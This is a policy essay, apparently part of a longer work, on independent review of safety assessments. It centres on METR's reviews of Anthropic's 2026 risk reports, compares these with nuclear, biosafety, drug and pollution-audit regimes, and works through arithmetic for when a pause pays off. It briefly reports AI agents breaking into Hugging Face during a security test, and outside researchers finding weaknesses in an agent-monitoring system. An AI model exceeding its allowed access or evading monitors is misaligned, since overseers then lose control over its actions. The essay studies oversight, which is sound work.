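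Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long chapter on *misalignment*, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The chapter's argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that the expected harm from known faults is low. Because the claims are laid out separately, a reviewer can challenge them one at a time.

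The August report also contained bad news. Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A worse disclosure, highlighted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, was that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. Anthropic probably would not have published this if it only wanted to reassure people. But readers know about it only because Anthropic chose to disclose it, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the risk reports rely largely on self-reporting.

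### When the policy requires a reviewer

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it.

A model is highly capable if the company concludes that it has crossed a threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for models to be able to replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to observe or expect AI progress at double the rate it would see without AI's help, with automation plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency,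 a ninefold improvement in all. A year at double the rate would bring

9 × 9 = 81

times. How fast AI is speeding up research is one of the hardest questions in a risk report, and Anthropic's own answer to it determines whether an outsider must check the report. The tiers for nuclear launches have the same flaw.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board, can also request a review of any risk report. Anthropic gave the trust this power in April 2026, along with the power to approve the reviewers the company selects (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review by the time the August report came out.

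As written, the terms of a required review are good, and close to those Anthropic proposed for outside evaluators in June. The reviewer must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company, and reasons to be candid. It sees the whole report except what the company must legally withhold. The company asks the reviewer to publish its findings within 30 days on whether the report gives enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether the public redactions are reasonable.

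But the policy sets no standard of doubt and attaches no consequence to a bad review, so Anthropic doesn't have to reply, correct the report or pause anything. The review usually starts after the chief executive has approved the report, although Anthropic says it will try to start reviews earlier.

### Five reviews by METR

| Published | What METR reviewed | What METR worked from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other materials |
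| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials |
| May 2026 | Section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report | The report and some non-public materials |
| October 2026 | Section on misalignment in the August 2026 risk report | The internal version of the report only |
| November 2026 | Section on automated research in the August 2026 risk report | The private version and extensive internal data |

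The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models sabotaging human efforts was very low but not negligible. METR accepted that conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. It also acknowledged that its methods would not yet be reliable if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

For the second, METR reviewed the report as it stood on 11 February 2026 and again after changes on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the February version mostly presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR published both reviews, so readers can compare the reviewers' opinions before and after the company's changes. The Dutch environmental commission could have avoided much of the argument over its Schiphol opinion by doing the same.

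The May 2026 review was much harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this claim. Part of the evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and METR criticised its size, the framing of its questions and the choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

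Simple arithmetic shows how little such a survey can prove. Suppose that 17% of a large staff would have answered "yes". A random sample of 16 would still contain no "yes" at all about one time in twenty:

0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

More broadly, METR objected that the report had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of the work itself. With only the report as evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because better evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

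METR told readers that the report was poor but that the model was probably safe anyway. This was more useful than the response of Arvidsson's reviewer, who would have stopped at the first finding and paused the model. The group that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study could not make a similar second finding because it had no better risk estimate to use instead. The drawback of METR's approach is that a company can publish a weak argument and leave the reviewer to supply a stronger one.

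According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether the company should have published them. A rule that covers only redactions would miss evidence that the company never included in its report.

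Anthropic's control over the text of reviews varied. For a pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) wrote a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the result. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. Even an unused veto can make a reviewer cautious. METR expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced a new policy on independent evaluators.

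### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The most important disagreement was over the public August report's statement that AI had sped up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

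METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a value of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was literally consistent with that figure but misleading, because the uncertainty was many times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, and the policy's duties begin at 2. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On this point, the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up research.

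The reviewers found this by reading both versions and doing a short calculation, without any new experiment. This suggests that a review law should always let the reviewer compare the public document with the private one.

However, METR published this review on 5 November, 83 days after Anthropic published the report on 14 August. Risk reports are due every three to six months, so a review that takes this long may appear just as the next report replaces the one it covers.

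### The evidence readers could not see

On the same day, METR published a larger study of its own, which estimated the speed-up directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

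Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the company's unreleased models, so it learned about them from company records and interviews.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The published estimates varied with the method:

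| Method | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same score under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. If progress was actually 2 times as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution, and the policy's threshold would look close. If progress was actually 1.4 times as fast, the threshold would be some way off. The published evidence doesn't show which figure is right.

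METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models.

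The list makes the redactions visible, but it doesn't let anyone check the reasoning, so readers who did not want to rely on Anthropic's judgement had to rely on METR's. METR admitted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of experts might have read it differently.

The review had two other limits. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. Such conflicts will be hard to avoid in a field this small. METR disclosed this one and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

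### How Anthropic responded

According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. The second reason is stronger here than it would be in most industries, because faster AI development is the danger METR was assessing. It justifies hiding the details from competitors, but not from a government official bound to keep them secret.

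Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the official review, saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The filing came five days after METR's publications, but this doesn't show that METR caused it. Anthropic had released newer models since July, and a company about to sell shares has its own reasons to disclose such information. Its basis also differed from METR's estimate, which covered progress that had already happened.

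The policy links the threshold to security projects, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, and outside review of risk reports, but not to a pause. The duty to obtain a review is open to argument. It applies to reports that cover a model that has crossed the threshold, and a company relying on expectations about future models could claim that no current model has. The next risk report will show how Anthropic interprets the requirement.

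### An investigation after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, then investigated. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days at its offices, studied about 1,300 transcripts and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI did not pay them. It could redact the report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

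Four weeks is fast for an account of more than 90 pages, and much faster than the August risk report's reviews. This was possible because OpenAI cooperated, but the investigators had no right to stay longer than six days if they had more questions. Air accident investigators, by contrast, usually have legal powers to secure evidence and question witnesses, and the airline doesn't decide how long their access lasts.

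### Other developers and government institutes

METR has done related work at other companies, but most of it tests models or safeguards instead of reviewing a written safety case. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" about conditions that could make the test results misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence in the results. METR's *Updates* also lists a review of the methods OpenAI used to test its downloadable gpt-oss models, along with OpenAI's response to the recommendations. Reviewing methods early, as the Kansas committee did, lets the company improve a test before anyone relies on the results.

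METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a fresh outside assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part in the pilot study. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR said none had editorial control. Except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. This study dealt with more valuable secrets than the one in November, so the heavy redaction in November was not inevitable.

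Follow-up is weaker. In October 2026, two outside researchers reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, after attacking it for three weeks. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

Government institutes also mostly test models. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. No government institute seems to have published a review like METR's of a developer's whole safety argument.

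### What legal powers could add

Voluntary review has done better than a sceptic might have expected. METR found a miscounted survey answer and a misleading sentence about a central safety question. It also interviewed staff, which the Illinois act does not clearly entitle an auditor to do. A company may well be more open with a reviewer it invited than with one the law requires.

But a company can withdraw an invitation, as Anthropic did when it dropped the check on computing power, and a developer with more to hide may never issue one. A statute could give reviewers a right to see documents, question staff and test unreleased models at every company above a certain size. It would also need to require good security from the reviewers, because each one is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

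A law could solve the redaction problem fairly simply by requiring that the full review go to officials with a duty of secrecy, and letting them or a judge decide what the public may read. Illinois failed to do this and gives its Attorney General only the redacted audit. In the meantime, Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Congress already has this power, but the subpoena would provide information about only one company at one point in time.

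How the reviewer is chosen is harder to fix. METR takes no fees from the developers for these reviews, and it raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in six months. But it can't do this work unless companies give it access, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Approval by Anthropic's trust helps, but the trust is part of how the company governs itself. If a public body appointed the reviewer, the reviewer could write a harsh report without risking its next invitation. However, the public body would have to find qualified people, and METR is currently the obvious candidate.

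The largest gap is that a negative review has no required consequence. In May, METR found that an Anthropic safety assessment did not support its conclusion, but nothing in Anthropic's policy required the company to restrict the model until it had fixed the argument. The policy recommends that third parties with authority over all leading developers determine whose safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations alone, because a developer that paused might be overtaken by less careful ones. A law could address this by binding all leading developers at once.

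## What the cases share, where they differ, and how much doubt should justify a pause

The FDA can halt a drug trial with a phone call, while no one has to act on a harsh review of an AI company's risk report. Most other arrangements fall between these extremes. The table compares the arrangements on the six questions and describes bills and proposals as they are intended to work.

| Case | Who appoints and pays | What the reviewer is asked | What it may see | When it reports | Standard of doubt | What follows from an adverse finding |
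|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | CERN's own advisory committee | Is the safety report right? | The safety papers | Shortly before start-up | None | Nothing required |
| Arvidsson's proposal | Preferably an international agency | Can the assessment be trusted? | Left open | Long before completion | Reasonable doubt about the assessment | Pause |
| US reactor safeguards committee | Regulator appoints, government pays | Is the plant safe enough? | Applicant's evidence, staff analysis | Before each permit or licence | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | Public advice; the plant waits for the regulator |
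| Reactor Safety Study | Regulator | Are the method and numbers sound? | The study, outside evidence | Three years afterwards | None | Regulator withdrew its endorsement; no reactor closed |
| Nuclear-powered spacecraft | Federal agencies | Does the safety analysis have gaps? | The safety analysis | From the basic design onwards | Limits on accident probability | Agency must consider it, but may launch |
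| Kansas animal laboratory | Congress named the reviewer, the department paid | Is the risk assessment adequate and valid? | The assessment, but not all its inputs | Before construction | Adequacy and validity | None automatic; the money waited only for the report |
| Boston laboratory | State asked the reviewer; residents sued | Is the assessment sound and credible? | The draft | After construction began | Sound and credible | New assessment; top-security rooms unused for years |
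| Pathogen research panel, 2017 | Health department | Do the benefits justify the risks? | Proposals that funders refer | Before funding | No number | Advice on funding |
| Dutch environmental commission | Commission picks the panel, authority pays a set fee | Is the information good enough? | The assessment, the site | Before approval | Essential information missing | Public advice |
| EU Habitats Directive | Permit authority, then courts | Is it certain that the site will not suffer? | Developer's evidence | Before approval | No reasonable scientific doubt | Refusal, with narrow exceptions |
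| US environmental law | Courts, if somebody sues | Did the agency look reasonably hard? | The agency's record | After approval | Deference to the agency | Possibly a new report; approval may stand |
| Drug monitoring committee | Sponsor | Should the trial go on? | Results hidden from the sponsor | During the trial | Thresholds set in advance | Sponsor decides, and nearly always agrees |
| FDA clinical hold | Government | Is the risk unreasonable, or impossible to judge? | The full application | Within 30 days, or later | Unreasonable risk, or too little information | Trial stops until the FDA lifts the hold |
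| FDA advisory committee | FDA | Whatever the FDA asks | Briefing papers | Before approval | A vote | FDA may disregard it |
| Illinois AI audit | Developer | Did the developer comply? | "Reasonably necessary" materials | Yearly from 2028 | Substantial compliance | Possible fine |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer; the largest also hire a licensed firm | Compliance; for the largest, do benefits outweigh risk? | Staff, systems and documents for the compliance audit | Yearly, or every six months | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension only if the Commerce Secretary orders it |
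| EU AI code | Developer | How does the model perform in tests? | The model | Before release | Developer judges | Nothing automatic |
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Developer invites; no fee | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | What the developer shares | Often months afterwards | None | Nothing required |

The Habitats Directive and the clinical hold are the only arrangements already in force under which an adverse finding by itself stops a project. In both, the body that makes the finding can also refuse permission. The more independent reviewers had to rely on somebody else to act on their findings.

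### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the regulator. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose the certificate for filing a false report. But plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

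The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits *backchecks*.
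- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the better half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke. Backchecks of the same plants found 59% over the limit. In the audits, 73% of readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the backchecks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Under the new rules, that share fell to about 5%.

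Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant wasn't paying them. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't fully explain the change in reporting.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in waste water, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. How the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have changed their behaviour in response to honest reports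 where they expected the regulator to act on them.

Gujarat's regulator adopted much of this in 2015. According to 3ie (2019), the new rules assigned auditors at random, set a fixed fee, and had academic auditors do rechecks. Plants pay the fee, but J-PAL explains that software picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can choose a lenient one.

### What carries over to expert judgement

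The lesson about hiring applies well to Illinois, where AI companies will choose their own auditors much as Gujarat's plants did. The Gujarat audit firms changed their reports when the terms of their work changed, which suggests that screening out dishonest auditors would have achieved less than changing who hired the auditors.

The remedy is harder to copy. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, and they doubt that some would work alone. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, but every plant in the new scheme got that change at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the rest. Accuracy pay also requires backchecks, in which a second engineer tests the same drain. A laboratory's risk assessment can't be checked this way, because nobody can measure the probability that the laboratory will start an epidemic.

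A regulator could still check parts of a reviewer's work by having someone else rerun a calculation or repeat a test on an AI model. It could also put a known error into one copy of a safety assessment and pay more to reviewers who found it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme by the economist Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The regulator would catch careless reviewers this way, but it would learn little about reviewers' chances of finding a mistake that nobody has thought of, which is the kind that matters most in a new science.

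Random assignment also needs a reasonably large pool of reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that only a few hundred people worldwide, in a handful of organisations, work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI systems. A lottery among three qualified groups, one of which helped design the test under review, would offer little protection. Frequent rotation would also waste effort, because a reviewer may need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

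Fees are also only one source of pressure on reviewers. METR charges developers nothing but depends on them for access. Many AI experts own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. The rest of the team would only have to disclose theirs, because excluding all shareholders might leave too few experts.

They list other ways to pay, including an industry levy, a pool run by a regulator, and payment by insurers, but do not recommend one. A levy or pool comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Insurers also want accurate answers, as they did about the early reactors. But an insurer can lose no more than the policy limit, so it has little reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one a thousand times worse.

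### Scope, access and timing

The Kansas committee could only reject an estimate, while METR, reviewing Anthropic, could add that it still thought the risk was low. A reviewer should first say whether the assessment can be trusted and then, if possible, give a rough range for the risk, with reasons. The range and any doubts about the assessment should appear together, because officials may quote the range and forget the doubts.

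The question reviewers are asked also needs to stay fixed. A drug monitoring committee's charter keeps it fixed, but it changed when the FDA consulted its advisers on aducanumab.

Access largely determined what reviewers could find, both in Kansas and at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues propose that every AI audit state one of four *assurance levels*, showing how much the auditor had to take on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. They say the leading companies should soon reach the next level, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word.

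Two less demanding rules help when a company withholds evidence. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois requires a developer to keep the unredacted audit for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. A court could in principle obtain that audit, though perhaps only after the harm had occurred.

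Early reviewers changed designs, as in Kansas, while late ones mostly changed documents, as in Boston. But an early review can go out of date, especially in AI, where a company may change a model every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the facts it relies on, so that its conclusion lapses when one of those facts changes. Reviewers of a reactor or a pathogen laboratory could do the same. For example, if the assessment assumes that everyone wears a respirator, the approval should lapse when they stop.

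### Silence and the power to stop

For most projects, the default rule for what happens when reviewers don't respond matters more than the wording of the standard, because reviewers are few and often slow. If the FDA doesn't respond, a new drug trial can start, but a trial on hold stays on hold. This makes sense because a busy regulator's silence is weak evidence about a routine application, whereas somebody has already found a specific problem with a trial on hold.

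A project that could kill very large numbers of people should wait for approval before it starts, since the harm from one mistaken approval may be irreversible. But this lets officials stop a project by doing nothing, as the suspended pathogen studies of 2025 showed. Giving the reviewer a deadline, and naming a substitute to take over if the reviewer misses it, would keep the safe default while preventing indefinite delay.

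Non-binding advice has sometimes worked, as with torcetrapib and the Schiphol rules, because the evidence was fairly easy to act on or the body with power had chosen to listen. When the finding is a disputed probability and the proponent wants to go ahead, advice alone will probably fail.

### Ranking the standards of doubt

The legal standards run from the hardest on the proponent to the easiest roughly as follows.

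| Standard | Where | Who must show what | Doubt about safety or the assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasonable scientific doubt | EU Habitats Directive | Proponent must show that there will be no harm | Safety, and in practice both |
| Reasonable doubt about reliability | Arvidsson's proposal | Reviewer must find a weakness in the assessment | Assessment |
| Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | US reactors | Applicant must satisfy the regulator | Safety |
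| Unreasonable risk, or too little information | FDA clinical hold | Regulator must identify the risk or the gap | Both |
| Reasonable grounds for concern | Wilson's proposed treaty | Expert body must identify the grounds | Safety |
| Serious question, then the balance of harm | English courts, some American ones | Claimant must raise the question and have a legal claim | Either |
| Imminent catastrophic risk | FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary must find the risk | Safety |
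| Likely success and likely irreparable harm | US Supreme Court's test for injunctions | Claimant must show both | Safety |
| A reasonable look at the effects | US environmental law | Claimant must show that the agency was unreasonable | Assessment |

Lawyers could dispute the order in the middle of this list. The FRONTIER Act would move up several places if courts read "imminent" as loosely as the bill's definition allows. The two ends are clearer, and they differ mainly in who has to produce the evidence. When nobody can verify a probability, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. A legislature that wants caution should therefore pay more attention to who bears that burden than to which adjective the law puts before "doubt".

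Doubt about safety and doubt about the assessment also call for different remedies. If a sound assessment shows that a laboratory is dangerous, the owner has to change the building or abandon the project. If the assessment is poor, the laboratory may still be safe, and competent assessors may be able to settle the question in a few months. The FRONTIER Act provides only for doubt about safety, Arvidsson's test provides only for doubt about the assessment, and the clinical hold covers both.

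### When is a pause worth its cost?

A simple rule is to pause when the expected loss that the pause would avert is greater than the cost of the delay. The cost must include any other danger that the project would have reduced in the meantime. Write *f* for the chance that the assessment has a fatal flaw, *q* for the chance of catastrophe if it does, *L* for the loss, and *r* for the share of that risk that the pause would remove. Then pause if

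f × q × L × r > cost of delay + harm from other risks

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a project could kill a million people. At $10 million a life, *L* is $10 trillion. Let *f* be 1% and *q* one in a thousand, and suppose three months of extra work has an even chance of finding and fixing the flaw, so that *r* is one half. The expected loss averted is

0.01 × 0.001 × $10 trillion × 0.5 = $50 million

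If an idle project costs $50 million a month, a three-month pause costs $150 million, and the project should go ahead. Changing one number at a time shows which of them decide the matter:

| Input | Low value | Loss averted | High value | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal flaw | 0.1% | $5 million | 10% | $500 million |
| Chance of catastrophe if flawed | 1 in a million | $50,000 | 1 in 10 | $5 billion |
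| Deaths | 10,000 | $500,000 | 8 billion | $400 billion |
| Share of risk removed | 10% | $10 million | 90% | $90 million |

The size of the disaster and the chance that it happens if there is a flaw matter far more than the other two factors. Reviewers mostly work on the chance of a flaw, so someone has to ask separately whether there is a believable route to catastrophe. Otherwise they may spend months on a number that barely affects the answer.

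Other risks can reverse the result. If the project were a vaccine expected to save 400 lives a year, a three-month delay would lead to 100 deaths, or a loss of $1 billion at the same value per life. That is twenty times the $50 million loss the pause would avert.

The share of risk removed depends on what people do during the pause. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a one-year halt to science during which nobody faces the risk of extinction. Humanity then faces the same dangerous period a year later. An idle pause like this mainly postpones the danger, so *r* in the rule above would be close to zero.

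AI is a more complicated case because models already in use remain dangerous during a pause in building new ones. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of each month spent with a given model from the danger of each step to a stronger one. A pause removes the danger of moving to a stronger model for as long as it lasts, but adds months of danger from the current one. It is worthwhile only if the safety research done in that time reduces later danger by more than the waiting adds.

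Gan analyses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk from each company at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. That cap is not very strict, since it allows a total risk of about 11% over a year. Without better safety methods, the final AI model in the paper's scenario would carry about 57 times the risk the cap allows. Meeting the cap would mean halving the risk 5.8 times, which would take about 17 months at 2.9 months per halving, with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could both keep to the cap and finish within the scenario's 30 months. Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan takes the main figures from the forecasters' judgement, so Gan's model is a better guide to which facts matter than to how long a pause should be.

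### What a fallible reviewer adds

The pause rule needs a value for the chance of a fatal flaw, and a review can change it. Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose that 1% of assessments have a fatal flaw, and that a reviewer catches 70% of those but wrongly faults 10% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 assessments:

| | Fatally flawed | Sound | Total | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse review | 70 | 990 | 1,060 | 6.6% |
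| Clean review | 30 | 8,910 | 8,940 | 0.3% |

A clean review cuts the chance that an assessment is flawed to about a third of its earlier level. An adverse review raises that chance more than sixfold, but about 14 in 15 adverse reviews are still of sound assessments. Flaws are rare, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are flaws.

Reviewers can make an adverse finding stronger evidence of a fatal flaw mainly by reducing false alarms. Catching 90% of flaws instead of 70% would raise the chance of a flaw after an adverse finding from 6.6% to only 8.3%, while wrongly faulting 2% of sound assessments instead of 10% would raise it to 26%. The Dutch commission found gaps in 91% of assessments in 2025, though it looks for missing information rather than fatal flaws. If a reviewer caught every fatal flaw but also faulted 91% of sound assessments, an adverse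 finding would raise the chance of a flaw from 1% to only 1.1%. A law that paused every project with such a finding would therefore pause sound projects almost as often as flawed ones.

In the worked example, an adverse review raises the expected loss that a pause would avert from $50 million to $330 million, so a three-month pause costing $150 million becomes worthwhile. A long pause is harder to justify, because the assessment is probably still sound. The sensible use of the three months is a second review by people who have not seen the first review's conclusions.

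If the second reviewer is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, another adverse finding raises the chance of a flaw to

(70 × 0.7) / (70 × 0.7 + 990 × 0.1) = 49 / 148 ≈ 33%

The loss averted is then about $1.7 billion, which would justify well over two years of delay if the work during that time still had an even chance of fixing the flaw. If the second review is clean, the chance falls to 2.3% and the loss averted to $115 million. That is less than another three months of delay would cost, so the project can resume.

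The second review lets 891 of the 990 sound projects go ahead, but also 21 of the 70 flawed ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If the project could kill all eight billion people, and the other numbers stayed the same, the rule would require a pause even after a clean first review, because the expected loss averted would still be $134 billion. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the averted loss would be $134,000. At the highest stakes, the review hardly affects the decision, which depends almost entirely on whether the feared mechanism is believable.

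Two reviewers who would make the same mistakes are no more useful than one. It is therefore worth losing some specialist knowledge to get a second reviewer who comes from another discipline or uses a different method.

### Limits that better drafting cannot remove

A law can create jobs for reviewers faster than people can learn to do them. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. Steady funding would attract more people, but they would need years to learn the work. People from other fields can help with parts of the job, as a philosopher did with the collider papers, and a statistician can check code from almost any field. But someone still has to understand the whole argument, and for the newest technologies there may be only a few people outside the project who can.

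Secrecy limits external review even when everyone acts in good faith. A law can require that an official see the evidence, but the public still cannot check what must stay secret, so most people will have to trust someone who has seen it. The law also cannot guarantee that the reviewer has seen everything. Brundage and colleagues describe a highest level of assurance, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but say it is not yet technically possible.

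Then there is the border. Nobody can move a 27-kilometre collider tunnel to escape a review law, but a company can train an AI model in another country's data centre, and a virologist can take a job abroad. It is unclear how often strict rules would drive projects away. The effect need not be large to matter. Suppose a law halves the risk of projects that stay, while those that leave become three times as dangerous. If a share *t* of projects leave, the law reduces total risk only if

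(1 − t) × 0.5 + t × 3 < 1

which means that fewer than one project in five may leave. Foreign rivals raise the same problem without anyone moving. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release, and both Chinese and American rules can keep foreign auditors away from the data. In the forecasts that Gan uses, a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading one stopped. On those figures, a pause of a few months would be affordable but one of several years would need an international agreement, whatever a national statute said.

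The hardest limit is that, as with the colliders, no later event is likely to show whether a probability such as one in a thousand was right. The reviewer's accuracy is just as uncertain, because the figures of 70% and 10% would have to come from cases where someone eventually learned the truth. Planted errors and disputes that later evidence settled, such as the one over the Reactor Safety Study's control rods, can supply some of those cases, but neither shows how well a reviewer would assess the first machine of its kind.
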